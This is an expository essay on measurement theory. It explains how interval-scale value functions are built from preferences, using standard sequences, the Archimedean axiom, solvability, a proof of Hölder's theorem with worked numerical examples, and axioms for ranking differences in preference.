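# Standard sequences and the Archimedean axiom: how interval-scale value functions are built from preferences

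## What an interval scale is and what a ranking leaves out

Decision theory represents a person's preferences by a value function, which gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. When the options are outcomes of lotteries or uncertain acts, economists call it a utility function. The order of the numbers is enough for some purposes, such as picking the best option from a menu. But someone weighing a likely small improvement against an unlikely large one also needs the sizes of the differences between the numbers, to know how much larger the second improvement is.

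Measurement theory is the branch of applied mathematics that studies how numbers can represent qualities such as length, loudness or preference. Some of its theorems show how non-numerical judgements can yield numbers whose differences are meaningful. The usual method is to construct a standard sequence, which is a series of items separated by equal steps, and count the steps. The count is useful only if it ends, and the Archimedean axiom is the assumption that it does.

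### Rankings and ordinal scales

The theorems begin with a weak order, a ranking that is complete and transitive. A ≽ B means "A is at least as good as B". Completeness means that for any two options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. Transitivity means that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Strict preference, A ≻ B, holds when A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, and indifference, A ∼ B, holds when A ≽ B and B ≽ A. The order is called "weak" because it allows ties. Luce and Suppes point out in *Representational Measurement Theory* that two objects of the same weight are generally still two objects, so a theory of measurement has to allow for ties.

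Real people do not always meet these conditions. A shopper who ignores small price differences may prefer phone A to phone B and phone B to phone C on quality, but choose C over A because the price gap between those two is large enough to notice. Similarly, a coffee drinker who cannot taste one extra grain of sugar may be indifferent between cups that differ by one grain, but not between cups that differ by a thousand. The theorems assume a weak order, which is an idealisation that excludes such cases.

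Giving numbers to a ranking is easy, at least for a finite list. Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, describes a step-by-step rule. Give the first item any positive number r. If the second item is better, give it r + 1/2, and if it is worse, r/2. An item that falls between two others gets their average, and so on down the list. Suppose that a person ranks three homes, a city flat A above a suburban house B above a cottage C, and that r = 1. Taking them in the order A, B, C, and halving again for the cottage, the rule gives

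v(A) = 1, v(B) = 1/2, v(C) = 1/4.

The gap from A to B is then twice the gap from B to C. But take the same three homes in the order C, A, B, and the rule gives

v(C) = 1, v(A) = 3/2, v(B) = 5/4,

and now the two gaps are equal. The person's preferences have not changed, only the order of the questions.

If v represents a ranking, so does f(v) for any strictly increasing function f, because such a function preserves order. For example, squaring the first set of numbers gives 1, 1/4 and 1/16, and the first gap becomes four times the second. A suitable f can put B anywhere between A and C, so the ratio of the gaps can be any positive number. The statement "the gap from A to B is twice the gap from B to C" therefore has no meaning yet, because nothing in the ranking makes it true or false. Numbers that can be transformed by any strictly increasing function and still represent the same ranking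 form an ordinal scale.

For finite and countable sets of options, an ordinal scale requires only a weak order. Uncountable sets also need a countable order-dense subset, which is a countable set containing, for any two options of different rank, an option that lies between them or ties with one of them. Köbberling and Wakker (2003), in *Preference Foundations for Nonexpected Utility*, use this condition when only one possible state of the world matters to the person, so that equal steps cannot be constructed. The resulting scale is still only ordinal.

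### Interval scales

An interval scale is a numerical scale on which the only free choices are the zero and the unit. If v is one acceptable set of numbers, then the others are exactly those of the form

v′ = αv + β, with α > 0.

The constant β moves the zero and α changes the size of the unit. Ratios of differences survive any such change, since β drops out of each difference and α cancels from the ratio:

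[v′(A) − v′(B)] / [v′(B) − v′(C)] = α[v(A) − v(B)] / α[v(B) − v(C)] = [v(A) − v(B)] / [v(B) − v(C)].

Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit is the standard example of an interval scale. The conversion is F = 1.8C + 32, so 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The second rise is twice the first on both scales, 20 degrees against 10 and 36 against 18. Ratios of the readings themselves are not preserved, since 40 is twice 20 but 104 is only about one and a half times 68. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, point out that saying today's maximum temperature is 1.10 times yesterday's has no clear meaning until one names the scale, whereas the ratio of two temperature differences can be reported without naming it. They list cardinal utility, the economists' name for utility with meaningful differences, among the interval scales.

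On an interval scale, we can still set v(C) = 0 and v(A) = 1 arbitrarily, but that uses up both free choices, so the value of B is then a fact about the person. If the gap from A to B is twice the gap from B to C, then v(B) = 1/3. We still can't conclude that the flat is some number of times as good as the cottage, because that ratio depends on where we put the zero.

The psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced this way of sorting scales in 1946. The types that matter here differ in how much freedom they leave:

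| Scale | Permitted change | What keeps its meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any strictly increasing function | order | a ranking of three homes |
| Interval | v′ = αv + β, α > 0 | order, ratios of differences | Celsius temperature |
| Ratio | v′ = αv, α > 0 | all of these, and ratios of values | length, mass |

### Representation and uniqueness theorems

Suppes and Zinnes divide the task of showing that a given set of numbers has one of these types into two problems. The first is to justify assigning numbers at all. A representation theorem does this by proving that if a qualitative structure satisfies certain axioms, then some function into the real numbers mirrors its relations. The second is to determine how much freedom is left in the assignment. A uniqueness theorem does this by describing how any two functions that mirror the same structure must be related. For a finite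 weak order, the representation theorem yields a function v with v(A) ≥ v(B) exactly when A ≽ B, and by the uniqueness theorem, any two such functions are related by a strictly increasing transformation.

How unique a scale is always depends on the numerical form chosen for it. People normally measure rods so that the number for two rods laid end to end is the sum of their separate numbers, which leaves only the unit open. If φ is such a measure of length, e^φ carries the same information, with multiplication in place of addition. People choose the additive form because it is convenient. Once they have, they can't square the numbers or take exponentials, because the new number for two rods laid end to end would not be the sum of the separate ones.

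Stevens sometimes claimed a scale type without a theorem to justify it. He asked listeners to assign numbers to sounds in proportion to how loud they seemed, and treated the answers as a ratio scale. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, object that intuition about a procedure is not enough, because a scale type is a theoretical notion that can be stated precisely only for an explicit axiomatic model of the procedure. The same objection applies to averaging people's 0-to-10 ratings of homes. The ratings may well match each person's ranking, but the exercise doesn't show that the step from 2 to 4 represents the same difference in value as the step from 6 to 8.

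The axioms in these theorems are either necessary or structural. A necessary axiom must hold if the representation exists. Transitivity is necessary because v(A) ≥ v(B) and v(B) ≥ v(C) imply v(A) ≥ v(C), so no numbers could represent an intransitive preference. A structural axiom restricts the theorem to structures that are rich or regular enough for the proof to work. It does not follow from the representation, so a representation may exist even where the axiom fails. An observed violation of a necessary axiom therefore refutes the numerical model, while a violation of a structural axiom shows only that the theorem does not cover the case.

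### Where equal steps come from

Turning a ranking into an interval scale requires equal steps, like those between the marks on a ruler. If we lay exact copies of a short rod end to end and mark where each one ends, the marks form a standard sequence, in which every step is the same nonzero length. Luce and Suppes give the centimetre marks on a metre ruler as their example. To measure another rod, we lay it alongside the sequence and count the marks it passes. If it ends between the 480th and 481st marks of a sequence built from one-millimetre rods, it is between 480 and 481 millimetres long. A finer sequence narrows the range, and a limit argument turns these ranges into an exact number.

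Preferences cannot be laid end to end as rods can, and in the first half of the twentieth century some took this to rule out measuring them. The physicist and philosopher Norman Campbell held that measurement from first principles always rests on a physical operation of combining objects. In a 1940 report, a majority of a British Association for the Advancement of Science committee on which he sat declared such measurement impossible in psychology. Luce and Suppes agree that the classical models of physical measurement mostly did not suit psychological phenomena, but they reject the conclusion that no sound psychological measurement is possible, and the later theorems support their view. Making a ruler requires a way to tell that two intervals are equal and a way to place one after the other. If B is the top of one interval and the bottom of the next, the intervals are already end to end,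 and only the test of equality is missing.

Such a test can come from a ranking of differences. Besides saying that A is better than B, the person judges whether the improvement from B to A is greater than the improvement from D to C. The aim is then to find a function v for which the first improvement ranks at least as high as the second exactly when v(A) − v(B) ≥ v(C) − v(D). This is the most direct route, but it requires a kind of judgement that a simple choice between two options does not reveal.

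A second attribute can do the same work using only ordinary preferences. Suppose that jobs differ in salary and in days of holiday, and that a person is indifferent between £30,000 with 15 days and £33,000 with 10 days. The rise of £3,000 exactly makes up for the loss of five days. Now start from £33,000 with 15 days and ask what salary with 10 days would be as good. If the answer is £37,000, then the rise from 33 to 37 makes up for the same loss, and so the salaries 30, 33 and 37 thousand are equally spaced in value, though not in pounds. The pair "10 days, 15 days" is the gauge, the fixed pair of levels that marks off each step. If the value of a job is a salary part v₁ plus a holiday part v₂, the first indifference gives

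v₁(33) − v₁(30) = v₂(15) − v₂(10),

and the second gives v₁(37) − v₁(33) the same right-hand side. The method depends on that additive form, and in particular on five days of holiday being worth as much to someone on £33,000 as to someone on £30,000.

Lotteries can also be used to compare differences in value. If a person is indifferent between having B for certain and a lottery with an even chance of A or C, and values a lottery at the average of its prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities, then U(B) = ½U(A) + ½U(C), which puts B halfway between A and C. Numerical probabilities aren't required. Köbberling and Wakker use prospects whose outcome depends on an uncertain event, and use a fixed pair of outcomes under one event to measure equal steps under another, much as holidays were used to measure steps in salary.

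### The Archimedean axiom and solvability

Counting steps assumes that enough of them will cover any distance. For the real numbers, it is a theorem that for any positive x and y there is a whole number n such that nx > y. *Controversies in the foundations of analysis* (2016) gives this formula as a reading of a definition in Book V of Euclid's *Elements*, where x and y are magnitudes such as line segments. According to *Contemporary Infinitesimalist Theories of Continua* (2018), the mathematician Otto Stolz noticed that Archimedes had used the principle as an explicit axiom in some of his works, and named it after him. Stolz also proved that any system of magnitudes of Euclid's kind that is continuous (has no gaps) obeys the axiom, while some systems with gaps break it. The ordinary rules for ordering and adding magnitudes therefore do not imply the axiom, so one must assume either it or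 something that entails it, such as continuity.

The Archimedean axiom for preferences uses standard sequences instead of "nx", because there is no such thing as n copies of an improvement. Under the axiom, every strictly bounded standard sequence is finite. A rising sequence is strictly bounded when some option is better than all its members, and a falling one when some option is worse than all of them. The axiom means that no step is infinitely small compared with another difference. If equal increases in value, starting from one job, could go on forever without reaching the value of another job, the second job would be infinitely better than the first, measured in those increases.

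Any real-valued scale on which the steps are equal forces the axiom. Let a₀, a₁, a₂, … be an endless rising sequence with steps of size δ > 0, and let b be better than every member. Then, for every n,

v(b) − v(a₀) > v(aₙ) − v(a₀) = nδ,

which contradicts the property of the real numbers just stated, with x = δ and y = v(b) − v(a₀). A falling sequence fails in the same way with the signs reversed. The axiom is thus necessary, and anyone who wants real numbers has already accepted it. That does not make it true of every preference. Some coherent rankings violate it, and it is a further question whether a finite number of observations could ever show that someone's preferences do.

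The other assumption that recurs in these theorems is solvability, which concerns whether there are items that produce exact ties. In the salary example, the second step needed a salary that, with 10 days of holiday, is exactly as good as £33,000 with 15. Unrestricted solvability requires that such a match always exists. This is a strong assumption, since there may be no salary on offer high enough to make up for losing every day of holiday. Restricted solvability requires a match only when one available salary is too high and another too low, in which case some salary in between must be exactly right. Köbberling and Wakker need only this restricted form, which they call solvability. It guarantees that a rising sequence can always be extended as long as some available outcome is at least as good as the next step requires.

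Solvability is a structural condition, which means that a numerical representation can exist without it. If employers pay only £30,000, £35,000 or £40,000, no job pays the £33,000 that would produce the tie, yet numbers may still represent the person's preferences among the available jobs. Subjective expected utility values an uncertain act by the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by the person's own probabilities. In Köbberling and Wakker's theorem for this rule, solvability is the only condition that is not necessary. They note that even a finite set of outcomes, such as a list of health states, can satisfy it, provided the states are equally spaced.

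## Counting copies of a small unit: Hölder's theorem

Hölder's theorem gives conditions under which counts with finer and finer rulers converge to exact numbers. The German mathematician Otto Hölder worked out most of the argument in a 1901 paper, which Michell and Ernst (1996) translated in *The Axioms of Quantity and the Theory of Measurement*. Michell notes in his introduction that Hölder never formally stated the theorem now named after him. Hölder assumes in the main text that quantities are continuous, but he adds in footnotes that much of the argument needs only the Archimedean axiom.

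Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky (1971), in *Construction of Numerical Functions*, proved a version with weaker assumptions and derived most of their other representation theorems from it. Rods are the easiest example, but the theorem also covers other things that people can rank by size and combine, such as improvements from one option to another. Once each improvement has a number, we can choose some option as the zero and add up the improvements from there. The result is an interval scale, because the theorem leaves the unit arbitrary and our choice of zero is arbitrary too.

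### Eight axioms about rods

Write a ≽ b for "rod a is at least as long as rod b", and a ∘ b for the rod we get by laying b at the end of a. To avoid ties, treat all rods of the same length as one rod, of which we have as many perfect copies as we like. Some joins may not exist, for instance because the workbench is too short. The axioms are:

1. The relation ≽ is a weak order, and no two different rods tie.
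2. If a and b join, then so do any two rods that are no longer than a and b respectively.
3. If a ≽ b, then c ∘ a ≽ c ∘ b, whenever c and a join.
4. If a ≽ b, then a ∘ c ≽ b ∘ c, whenever a and c join.
5. If either of (a ∘ b) ∘ c and a ∘ (b ∘ c) exists, so does the other, and they are the same rod (associativity).
6. A join is longer than its first part: a ∘ b ≻ a (positivity).
7. If a ≻ b, then there is a rod c with a ≽ b ∘ c (regularity).
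8. For any a and b, only finitely many of the rods a, 2a, 3a, … are shorter than b (the Archimedean axiom).

Here 2a means a ∘ a, 3a means 2a ∘ a, and so on as long as the joins exist. The rods a, 2a, 3a, … form a standard sequence. Axioms 3 and 4 together are monotonicity. Regularity is a weak solvability condition. When one rod is longer than another, some rod must fit into the gap, but it needn't fill the gap exactly.

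A semigroup is a set with an associative way of combining its members. Krantz and colleagues call a structure that satisfies axioms 1 to 5 an ordered local semigroup, "local" because only small enough members need to combine. If it also satisfies the other three axioms, it is an Archimedean, regular, positive, ordered local semigroup. The positive real numbers are an example if we add two of them only when their sum is below some fixed limit Q.

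Some restrictions on joining violate axiom 5. Suppose that we can join x and y only when x² + y² < 1. Then we can join 0.2 with 0.2, since the squares sum to 0.08, and join the result, 0.4, with 0.9, since the squares sum to 0.97. But if we group the same three numbers the other way, joining 0.2 with 0.9 first, we get 1.1, which we can't join with the remaining 0.2 because the squares sum to 1.25.

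The theorem states that if the eight axioms hold, then there is a function φ that gives every rod a positive number, such that

a ≽ b exactly when φ(a) ≥ φ(b), and φ(a ∘ b) = φ(a) + φ(b) whenever a and b join.

Any other function with these two properties is αφ for some α > 0, with a possible exception for the longest rod.

### Defining the count

To compare the lengths of b and c, we can choose a short rod a and see how many copies of it each one takes. For b ≻ a, let N(a,b) be the number of copies of a needed to reach b, so that N(a,b) − 1 copies still fall short:

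(N(a,b) − 1)a ≺ b ≼ N(a,b)a.

If a and b are the same rod, N(a,b) = 1. On a short workbench, the last copy may not fit, and then N(a,b)a does not exist. The formal definition avoids this problem by using only the left-hand side, defining N(a,b) − 1 as the largest number of copies that fall short of b.

This definition requires the Archimedean axiom. A set of whole numbers has a largest member only if it is finite, and axiom 8 ensures that only finitely many multiples fall short of b.

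The natural estimate of the ratio φ(b)/φ(c) is N(a,b)/N(a,c). How good it is depends on whether the collection has a shortest rod.

### When there is a shortest rod

Suppose that a is the shortest rod, as when the rods are chains of identical links and a is a single link. Then every rod b is exactly as long as N(a,b) copies of a.

To prove this, let k = N(a,b) − 1, the largest number of copies that fall short of b. Since b ≻ ka, regularity gives a rod c with b ≽ ka ∘ c. No rod is shorter than a, so c ≽ a, and by monotonicity b ≽ ka ∘ a = (k + 1)a. But b cannot be strictly longer than (k + 1)a, because then k + 1 copies would also fall short. Therefore b = (k + 1)a = N(a,b)a.

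We can now set φ(b) = N(a,b). Longer rods contain more copies of a, and joining b to c gives a rod of N(a,b) + N(a,c) copies, so φ preserves order and is additive. Any other additive function φ′ must satisfy φ′(b) = N(a,b)φ′(a), so φ is unique up to the choice of unit.

### Halving when there is no shortest rod

Without a shortest rod, there may be no unit that divides every rod exactly. We then need smaller and smaller units, but the axioms do not guarantee that a rod can be cut in half. Regularity gives us a rod at most half as long as rod *a*, which is nearly as good.

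Take any rod a′ shorter than a. By regularity, there is a rod a″ with a ≽ a′ ∘ a″. Let d be the shorter of a′ and a″. Then monotonicity gives

a ≽ a′ ∘ a″ ≽ d ∘ d = 2d.

For example, if a is 10 cm long and we choose an a′ of 7 cm, then by regularity some rod fits into the remaining 3 cm. If that rod is 2 cm long, we take it as d, and two copies of it fit within 10 cm. Hölder used the same trick in 1901, though his axioms supplied a rod that filled the gap exactly. *Ordered groups and topology* (2015) contains a similar step for ordered groups, which have a zero and negatives. There we can find the gap by subtraction, so regularity holds automatically.

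Repeating the step gives a sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, … in which each rod is at most half as long as the one before, so that

aₘ ≽ 2ⁿaₘ₊ₙ.

If we start from one metre, ten rounds bring us below a millimetre. We still have to show that the sequence gets below every rod b in the collection. If it did not, then for some b we would have a₁ ≽ 2ⁿaₙ₊₁ ≽ 2ⁿb for every n, and infinitely many multiples of b would be shorter than a₁. The Archimedean axiom, which also keeps N(a,b) finite, rules this out.

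The counts therefore grow without limit, because if N(aₘ,b) − 1 copies of aₘ fall short of b, then so do 2ⁿ times as many copies of aₘ₊ₙ.

### Why the ratio of the counts converges

Suppose that we change from a unit a to a smaller unit a′. If 10 copies of a′ reach a, and 32 copies of a reach b, then 320 copies of a′ certainly reach b, although fewer may be enough. Similarly, 9 copies of a′ fall short of a and 31 copies of a fall short of b, so 9 × 31 = 279 copies of a′ fall short of b. In general,

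[N(a′,a) − 1][N(a,b) − 1] ≤ N(a′,b) − 1 < N(a′,a)N(a,b).

When both counts on the right are large, subtracting 1 from each makes little difference to their product, and so

N(a′,b) ≈ N(a′,a)N(a,b).

For instance, let b have length π. With a = 0.1 and a′ = 0.01, the product is 10 × 32 = 320 and the true count is 315, an error of 1.6 per cent. With a = 0.01 and a′ = 0.0001, the product is 100 × 315 = 31,500 and the true count is 31,416, an error of less than 0.3 per cent.

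The factor N(a′,a) does not depend on b. If we measure c with the same two units, the same factor appears, so it cancels when we divide the count for b by the count for c. Krantz and colleagues compare this to a change from feet to millimetres, which multiplies all measurements by about the same number and leaves their ratios about the same.

To turn this into a proof, take a coarse unit aₘ and a finer one aₙ from the halving sequence. Use the upper bound for b and the lower bound for c, and divide:

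[N(aₙ,b) − 1] / [N(aₙ,c) − 1] < {N(aₙ,aₘ) / [N(aₙ,aₘ) − 1]} × {N(aₘ,b) / [N(aₘ,c) − 1]}.

As n grows with m fixed, N(aₙ,aₘ) grows without limit, so the first factor on the right tends to 1. After the coarse measurement with aₘ, later and finer ones therefore cannot keep giving a ratio much above N(aₘ,b)/[N(aₘ,c) − 1].

Suppose the ratios did not converge, but kept returning close to both a low value L and a higher value H. We could then choose a unit aₘ so fine that the right-hand side was close to L. From some point on, every ratio would be close to L or below it, so the ratios could not return to H. Therefore H and L must be equal.

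The ratios are also bounded above, because the first factor on the right is at most 2 (x/(x − 1) ≤ 2 for every whole number x ≥ 2) and the other factor is fixed. Swapping b and c shows that the ratios are bounded away from zero too, so the limit is a positive real number.

Any rod e, other than the longest, can serve as the unit of measurement. We then define

φ(b) = lim N(aₘ,b)/N(aₘ,e) as m → ∞,

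which makes φ(e) = 1. Someone else might pick different rods at each halving and get a different sequence of units. But if we merge the two sequences into one, the ratios along the merged sequence also converge, so both people must arrive at the same limit.

### Additivity, order and uniqueness

If N(a,b) − 1 copies of a fit within b, and N(a,c) − 1 within c, then the two lots together fit within b ∘ c. And N(a,b) + N(a,c) copies are enough to reach its end. Therefore

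N(a,b) + N(a,c) − 2 ≤ N(a,b ∘ c) ≤ N(a,b) + N(a,c).

The count for the join is at most two below the sum of the separate counts, however small the unit. For rods of length π and √2, for example, the separate counts add up to 47, 457 and 4,557 for units of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, while the counts for the joined rod are 46, 456 and 4,556. As the unit shrinks, N(a,e) grows without limit, so the discrepancy divided by N(a,e) goes to zero, and φ(b ∘ c) = φ(b) + φ(c).

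Order needs a little care. If b ≻ c, then b takes at least as many copies of any unit as c does, so φ(b) ≥ φ(c). But a limit can turn a strict inequality into an equality, and we have to exclude that. Regularity gives a rod c′ with b ≽ c ∘ c′, and then

φ(b) ≥ φ(c ∘ c′) = φ(c) + φ(c′) > φ(c),

because φ(c′) is positive.

For uniqueness, let φ be any function that preserves order and is additive, whether or not it came from the construction above. For a small enough unit a, the definition of the count gives

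[N(a,b) − 1]φ(a) < φ(b) ≤ N(a,b)φ(a),

and the same holds with c in place of b. Dividing the lowest possible value of φ(b) by the highest possible value of φ(c), and then the highest by the lowest, yields

[N(a,b) − 1] / N(a,c) < φ(b)/φ(c) < N(a,b) / [N(a,c) − 1].

The two bounds contain only counts, so they are the same for every acceptable φ. As a shrinks, both bounds converge to the same number. Any two acceptable functions therefore give the same ratio φ(b)/φ(c) for all b and c, so one is a constant multiple of the other.

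The exception is a longest rod that is not a join of shorter ones. For example, a collection might contain a rod of every length below one metre, where two rods join only if their total is below one metre, and one more rod that is longer than all of these and joins with nothing. We can give that longest rod any number from 1 upwards, because joined copies of a shorter rod are never as long as it is.

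### How accurate a finite count is

The bounds also show what we can learn from a single pair of counts, before taking any limit. Suppose rod b has length π and rod c has length √2. The true ratio is then about 2.2214, and no unit divides both rods exactly.

| Unit a | N(a,b) | N(a,c) | Lower bound | N(a,b)/N(a,c) | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32 | 15 | 31/15 ≈ 2.0667 | 2.1333 | 32/14 ≈ 2.2857 |
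| 0.01 | 315 | 142 | 314/142 ≈ 2.2113 | 2.2183 | 315/141 ≈ 2.2340 |
| 0.001 | 3,142 | 1,415 | 3,141/1,415 ≈ 2.2198 | 2.2205 | 3,142/1,414 ≈ 2.2221 |

Each tenfold reduction of the unit shrinks the distance between the bounds about tenfold, from 0.219 to 0.023 to 0.0023. As a rule of thumb, the proportional error of the estimate is at most about one divided by the smaller count. For the unit of 0.01 this limit is 0.7 per cent, and the actual error is 0.14 per cent. Someone who wants to be within one per cent therefore knows in advance that a unit giving counts somewhat above 100 will be small enough.

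Krantz and colleagues contrast this with purely ordinal scales on uncountable sets. For those scales, the usual method is to number a countable order-dense subset first and then place every other item by a limit. Finding the number for one of these other items may require going through infinitely many members of the subset. The notion of a nearly right number is also meaningless here, because an ordinal scale fixes only the order.

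### Hölder's way of counting

Hölder compared multiples of two magnitudes, a and b, instead of shrinking the unit. If ν copies of a are longer than μ copies of b, the fraction μ/ν is less than the ratio of a to b. Otherwise, it is greater than or equal to the ratio. This sorts the positive fractions into a lower and an upper class, and the ratio is the real number at the boundary. The Archimedean axiom ensures that neither class is empty.

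Eric (2025), in *OrderedSemigroups*, gives a modern proof of this kind. Let q(p) be the number of whole copies of a fixed unit f that fit in p copies of the object g laid end to end. q(m + n) differs from q(m) + q(n) by at most 1, and this near-additivity makes q(p)/p converge. If g has length π and f has length √2, then 10, 100 and 1,000 copies of g contain 22, 222 and 2,221 copies of f, which gives estimates of 2.2, 2.22 and 2.221.

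This proof needs no halving and no separate treatment of collections with a shortest rod, but it would be an impractical way to measure length. If the lengths are in metres, the third estimate requires more than three kilometres of rods, whereas the other method can get similar accuracy from a ruler with millimetre marks. Krantz and colleagues object to the classical proofs for this reason. These proofs also use na for every n, so they don't extend to collections in which long joins don't exist.

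This practical objection might not have bothered Hölder. According to Michell and Ernst's introduction, he wanted to know what structure an attribute must have for the ratios of its magnitudes to be real numbers, and was not trying to describe how people measure things in practice. But the objection has some force for a theorem about preferences, because there may be no option good enough to represent a thousand copies of a large improvement.

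### What each axiom contributes

| Axiom | Role in the proof | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order without ties (1) | For any number of copies, settles whether they fall short of b | necessary |
| Shorter rods join (2) | Lets us form multiples of small units | structural |
| Monotonicity (3, 4) | Lets us replace rods by shorter or longer ones in a join, as in the halving step and the proof of additivity | necessary |
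| Associativity (5) | Makes na the same rod however we group the copies | equality necessary, existence of the joins structural |
| Positivity (6) | Makes the sequence a, 2a, 3a, … rise | necessary |
| Regularity (7) | Makes counting exact when there is a shortest rod, and otherwise provides the halving step; keeps the order strict in the limit | structural |
| Archimedean axiom (8) | Makes the count finite, and takes the halving sequence below every rod | necessary |

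Without regularity, the Archimedean axiom does not rule out everything infinitely small. Suppose each rod has a length and some number of drops of paint on it. We rank rods by length and use the paint only to break ties. When we join two rods, we add their lengths and their drops. Enough copies of any rod will exceed any other rod, so the Archimedean axiom holds.

A one-metre rod with a single drop of paint ranks above a plain one-metre rod, yet n painted rods rank below n + 1 plain ones for every n. If an additive φ gave the painted rod a larger number than the plain one, n times the difference would have to be less than φ of the plain rod for every n, which is impossible for real numbers. Regularity fails because adding any rod to the plain one, however short, makes the combination rank above the painted rod.

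Binder (2016), in *Non-Anomalous Semigroups and Real Numbers*, calls two such elements an anomalous pair, a notion he credits to Alimov. He proves that a semigroup without anomalous pairs must be Archimedean, so excluding them is the stronger condition. When any two elements can be combined, this condition can also replace regularity. Following Alimov, Binder proves that every ordered semigroup without anomalous pairs has an additive, order-preserving representation in the real numbers. Luce and Suppes mention a comparable 1968 result by Roberts and Luce, who reformulated the Archimedean axiom and could then drop solvability.

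The equality of a ∘ b and b ∘ a is not one of the eight axioms, and the proof never uses it. It follows from the theorem, because both joins have the number φ(a) + φ(b), and two different rods can't have the same number. Hölder proved it directly. If μ copies of a small unit c are needed to exceed a and ν copies to exceed b, then a ∘ b and b ∘ a are each at least as long as μ + ν − 2 copies of c and shorter than μ + ν copies, so they differ by less than 2c. If they differed at all, we could choose c so small that 2c was less than the difference, a contradiction.

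Falmagne (2012), in *On a bounded version of Hölder's Theorem*, argues that experiments can answer whether the order of combination matters, and he objects to deriving the answer from doubtful assumptions. In his view, the regularity axiom essentially asserts that there are arbitrarily small elements. This is implausible in the study of sensation, since people can't detect very faint stimuli.

This reading of axiom 7 is slightly too strong, because the positive whole numbers satisfy the axiom and have a smallest member. (Luce and Suppes's version, with a ≻ b ∘ c instead of a ≽ b ∘ c, does require ever smaller elements.) But the objection still applies to many realistic collections. For example, a collection of rods of every length from 50 mm to 200 mm includes rods of 50 and 51 mm, so axiom 7 requires it to include a rod of 1 mm or less, but its shortest rod is 50 mm.

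Falmagne's own version assumes commutativity as a separate axiom and does without very small or very large elements. It can do so because its standard sequences use the difference between two elements as the step. Start with x and a slightly larger y. The sequence begins with x₁ = x, and each new term xₙ must satisfy

y ∘ xₙ₋₁ = x ∘ xₙ.

With x = 50 mm and y = 51 mm, the second term is 51 mm, because 51 + 50 = 50 + 51, and the third is 52 mm, because 51 + 51 = 50 + 52. The sequence rises in steps of 1 mm, although no rod in the collection is shorter than 50 mm. Falmagne's Archimedean condition is that only finitely many terms of such a sequence lie at or below any given element. The rods of 50 and 51 mm serve as a gauge, just as 10 and 15 days of holiday did for salaries.

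## Ranking differences in preference directly

We can lay the differences between options end to end, even though we cannot do this with the options themselves. The improvement from a studio to a flat and the improvement from that flat to a house together make up the improvement from the studio to the house. If a person can rank such improvements by size, we can count them much as we counted rods.

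Write ab for the change from b to a. The ranking ab ≽ cd means that the change from b to a is at least as great an improvement as the change from d to c. When b is better than a, ab is a change for the worse, which ranks below no change at all. We want a value function v such that

ab ≽ cd exactly when v(a) − v(b) ≥ v(c) − v(d).

Setting both c and d equal to b gives ab ≽ bb exactly when v(a) ≥ v(b), which is ordinary preference. The ranking of differences therefore determines the ranking of options.

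### From Pareto to Suppes and Winet

*Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) traces the idea of ranking differences in preference to the economist Vilfredo Pareto. In 1909 Pareto wrote that a consumer comparing four baskets of goods, w, x, y and z, can know whether he gains more by moving from x to w or from z to y. But he thought such comparisons too imprecise for science, and built his theory of demand on the ranking of baskets alone. Oskar Lange revived the comparisons in 1934 as a basis for cardinal utility, but his proof was unsound. The mathematician Franz Alt gave a sound proof in 1936, and his theorem is among the earliest representation theorems.

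Alt started from a relation between pairs of options, which *An Axiom for Concavifiable Preferences in View of Alt's Theory* (2021) interprets as comparing the "strength of the improvement" in each pair. According to *On the notion of measurable utility* (2023), his conditions amounted to completeness, transitivity, continuity, a form of additivity and an Archimedean property. Few people noticed his paper at the time. Suppes and Winet published eleven axioms of their own in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences* (1955), citing Lange but not Alt.

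Suppes and Winet ranked the sizes of gaps without regard to direction. The gap between x and y always equals the gap between y and x, and a separate preference relation settles which of the two is better. Their theorem gives an interval scale on which the gap between x and y is no larger than the gap between z and w exactly when

|v(x) − v(y)| ≤ |v(z) − v(w)|.

Baccelli and Mongin find this odd in a paper about preferences, because it seems to make a person indifferent between moving up the scale and moving down it. The criticism is right if the relation ranks exchanges the person would like to make. If it only compares the sizes of gaps, which is how Suppes and Winet define it, the equality is harmless. But then we cannot read the relation directly from choices between exchanges, because direction matters in those choices.

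The eleven axioms also require a midpoint between any two options. Suppes and Winet considered this more reasonable than requiring, say, an option one seventh of the way along, since psychologists were already asking people to pick a tone halfway between two others. The requirement rules out any finite set of options unless they all tie, because each new midpoint creates two smaller gaps that must also have midpoints. Suppes and Winet admit that their own example, a set of six household appliances, cannot satisfy the axioms.

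### Five axioms for differences

In a later chapter of the book that contains *Construction of Numerical Functions*, Krantz and his co-authors dropped the midpoints and kept track of direction. Their algebraic-difference structure has five axioms:

1. The relation ≽ is a weak order on pairs of options.
2. If ab ≽ cd, then dc ≽ ba (sign reversal).
3. If ab ≽ a′b′ and bc ≽ b′c′, then ac ≽ a′c′ (concatenation).
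4. If ab ≽ cd ≽ aa, then there are options x and y such that ax ∼ cd ∼ yb (solvability).
5. Every strictly bounded standard sequence is finite (the Archimedean axiom).

A standard sequence is now a series of options a₁, a₂, a₃, … in which the changes a₂a₁, a₃a₂, a₄a₃ and so on all tie with each other, and none of them ties with making no change.

By sign reversal, if one improvement is greater than another, undoing the first is a greater loss than undoing the second. This is compatible with feeling losses more keenly than gains, because the relation never compares the size of a loss with that of a gain. The axiom also implies that all null changes tie, because completeness gives aa ≽ bb or bb ≽ aa, and reversing either one gives the other.

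Concatenation is the axiom that makes addition possible. Suppose someone judges that moving from a studio to a flat is a greater improvement than moving from a bicycle to a scooter, and that moving from the flat to a house is a greater improvement than moving from the scooter to a car. Then the whole move from studio to house must be at least as great an improvement as the whole move from bicycle to car. Any v that represents the first two judgements has

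v(flat) − v(studio) ≥ v(scooter) − v(bicycle),

v(house) − v(flat) ≥ v(car) − v(scooter),

and adding the two lines cancels the flat and the scooter.

Solvability lets us mark off a smaller improvement inside a larger one, starting from either end. It is the only structural axiom of the five, and the other four are necessary.

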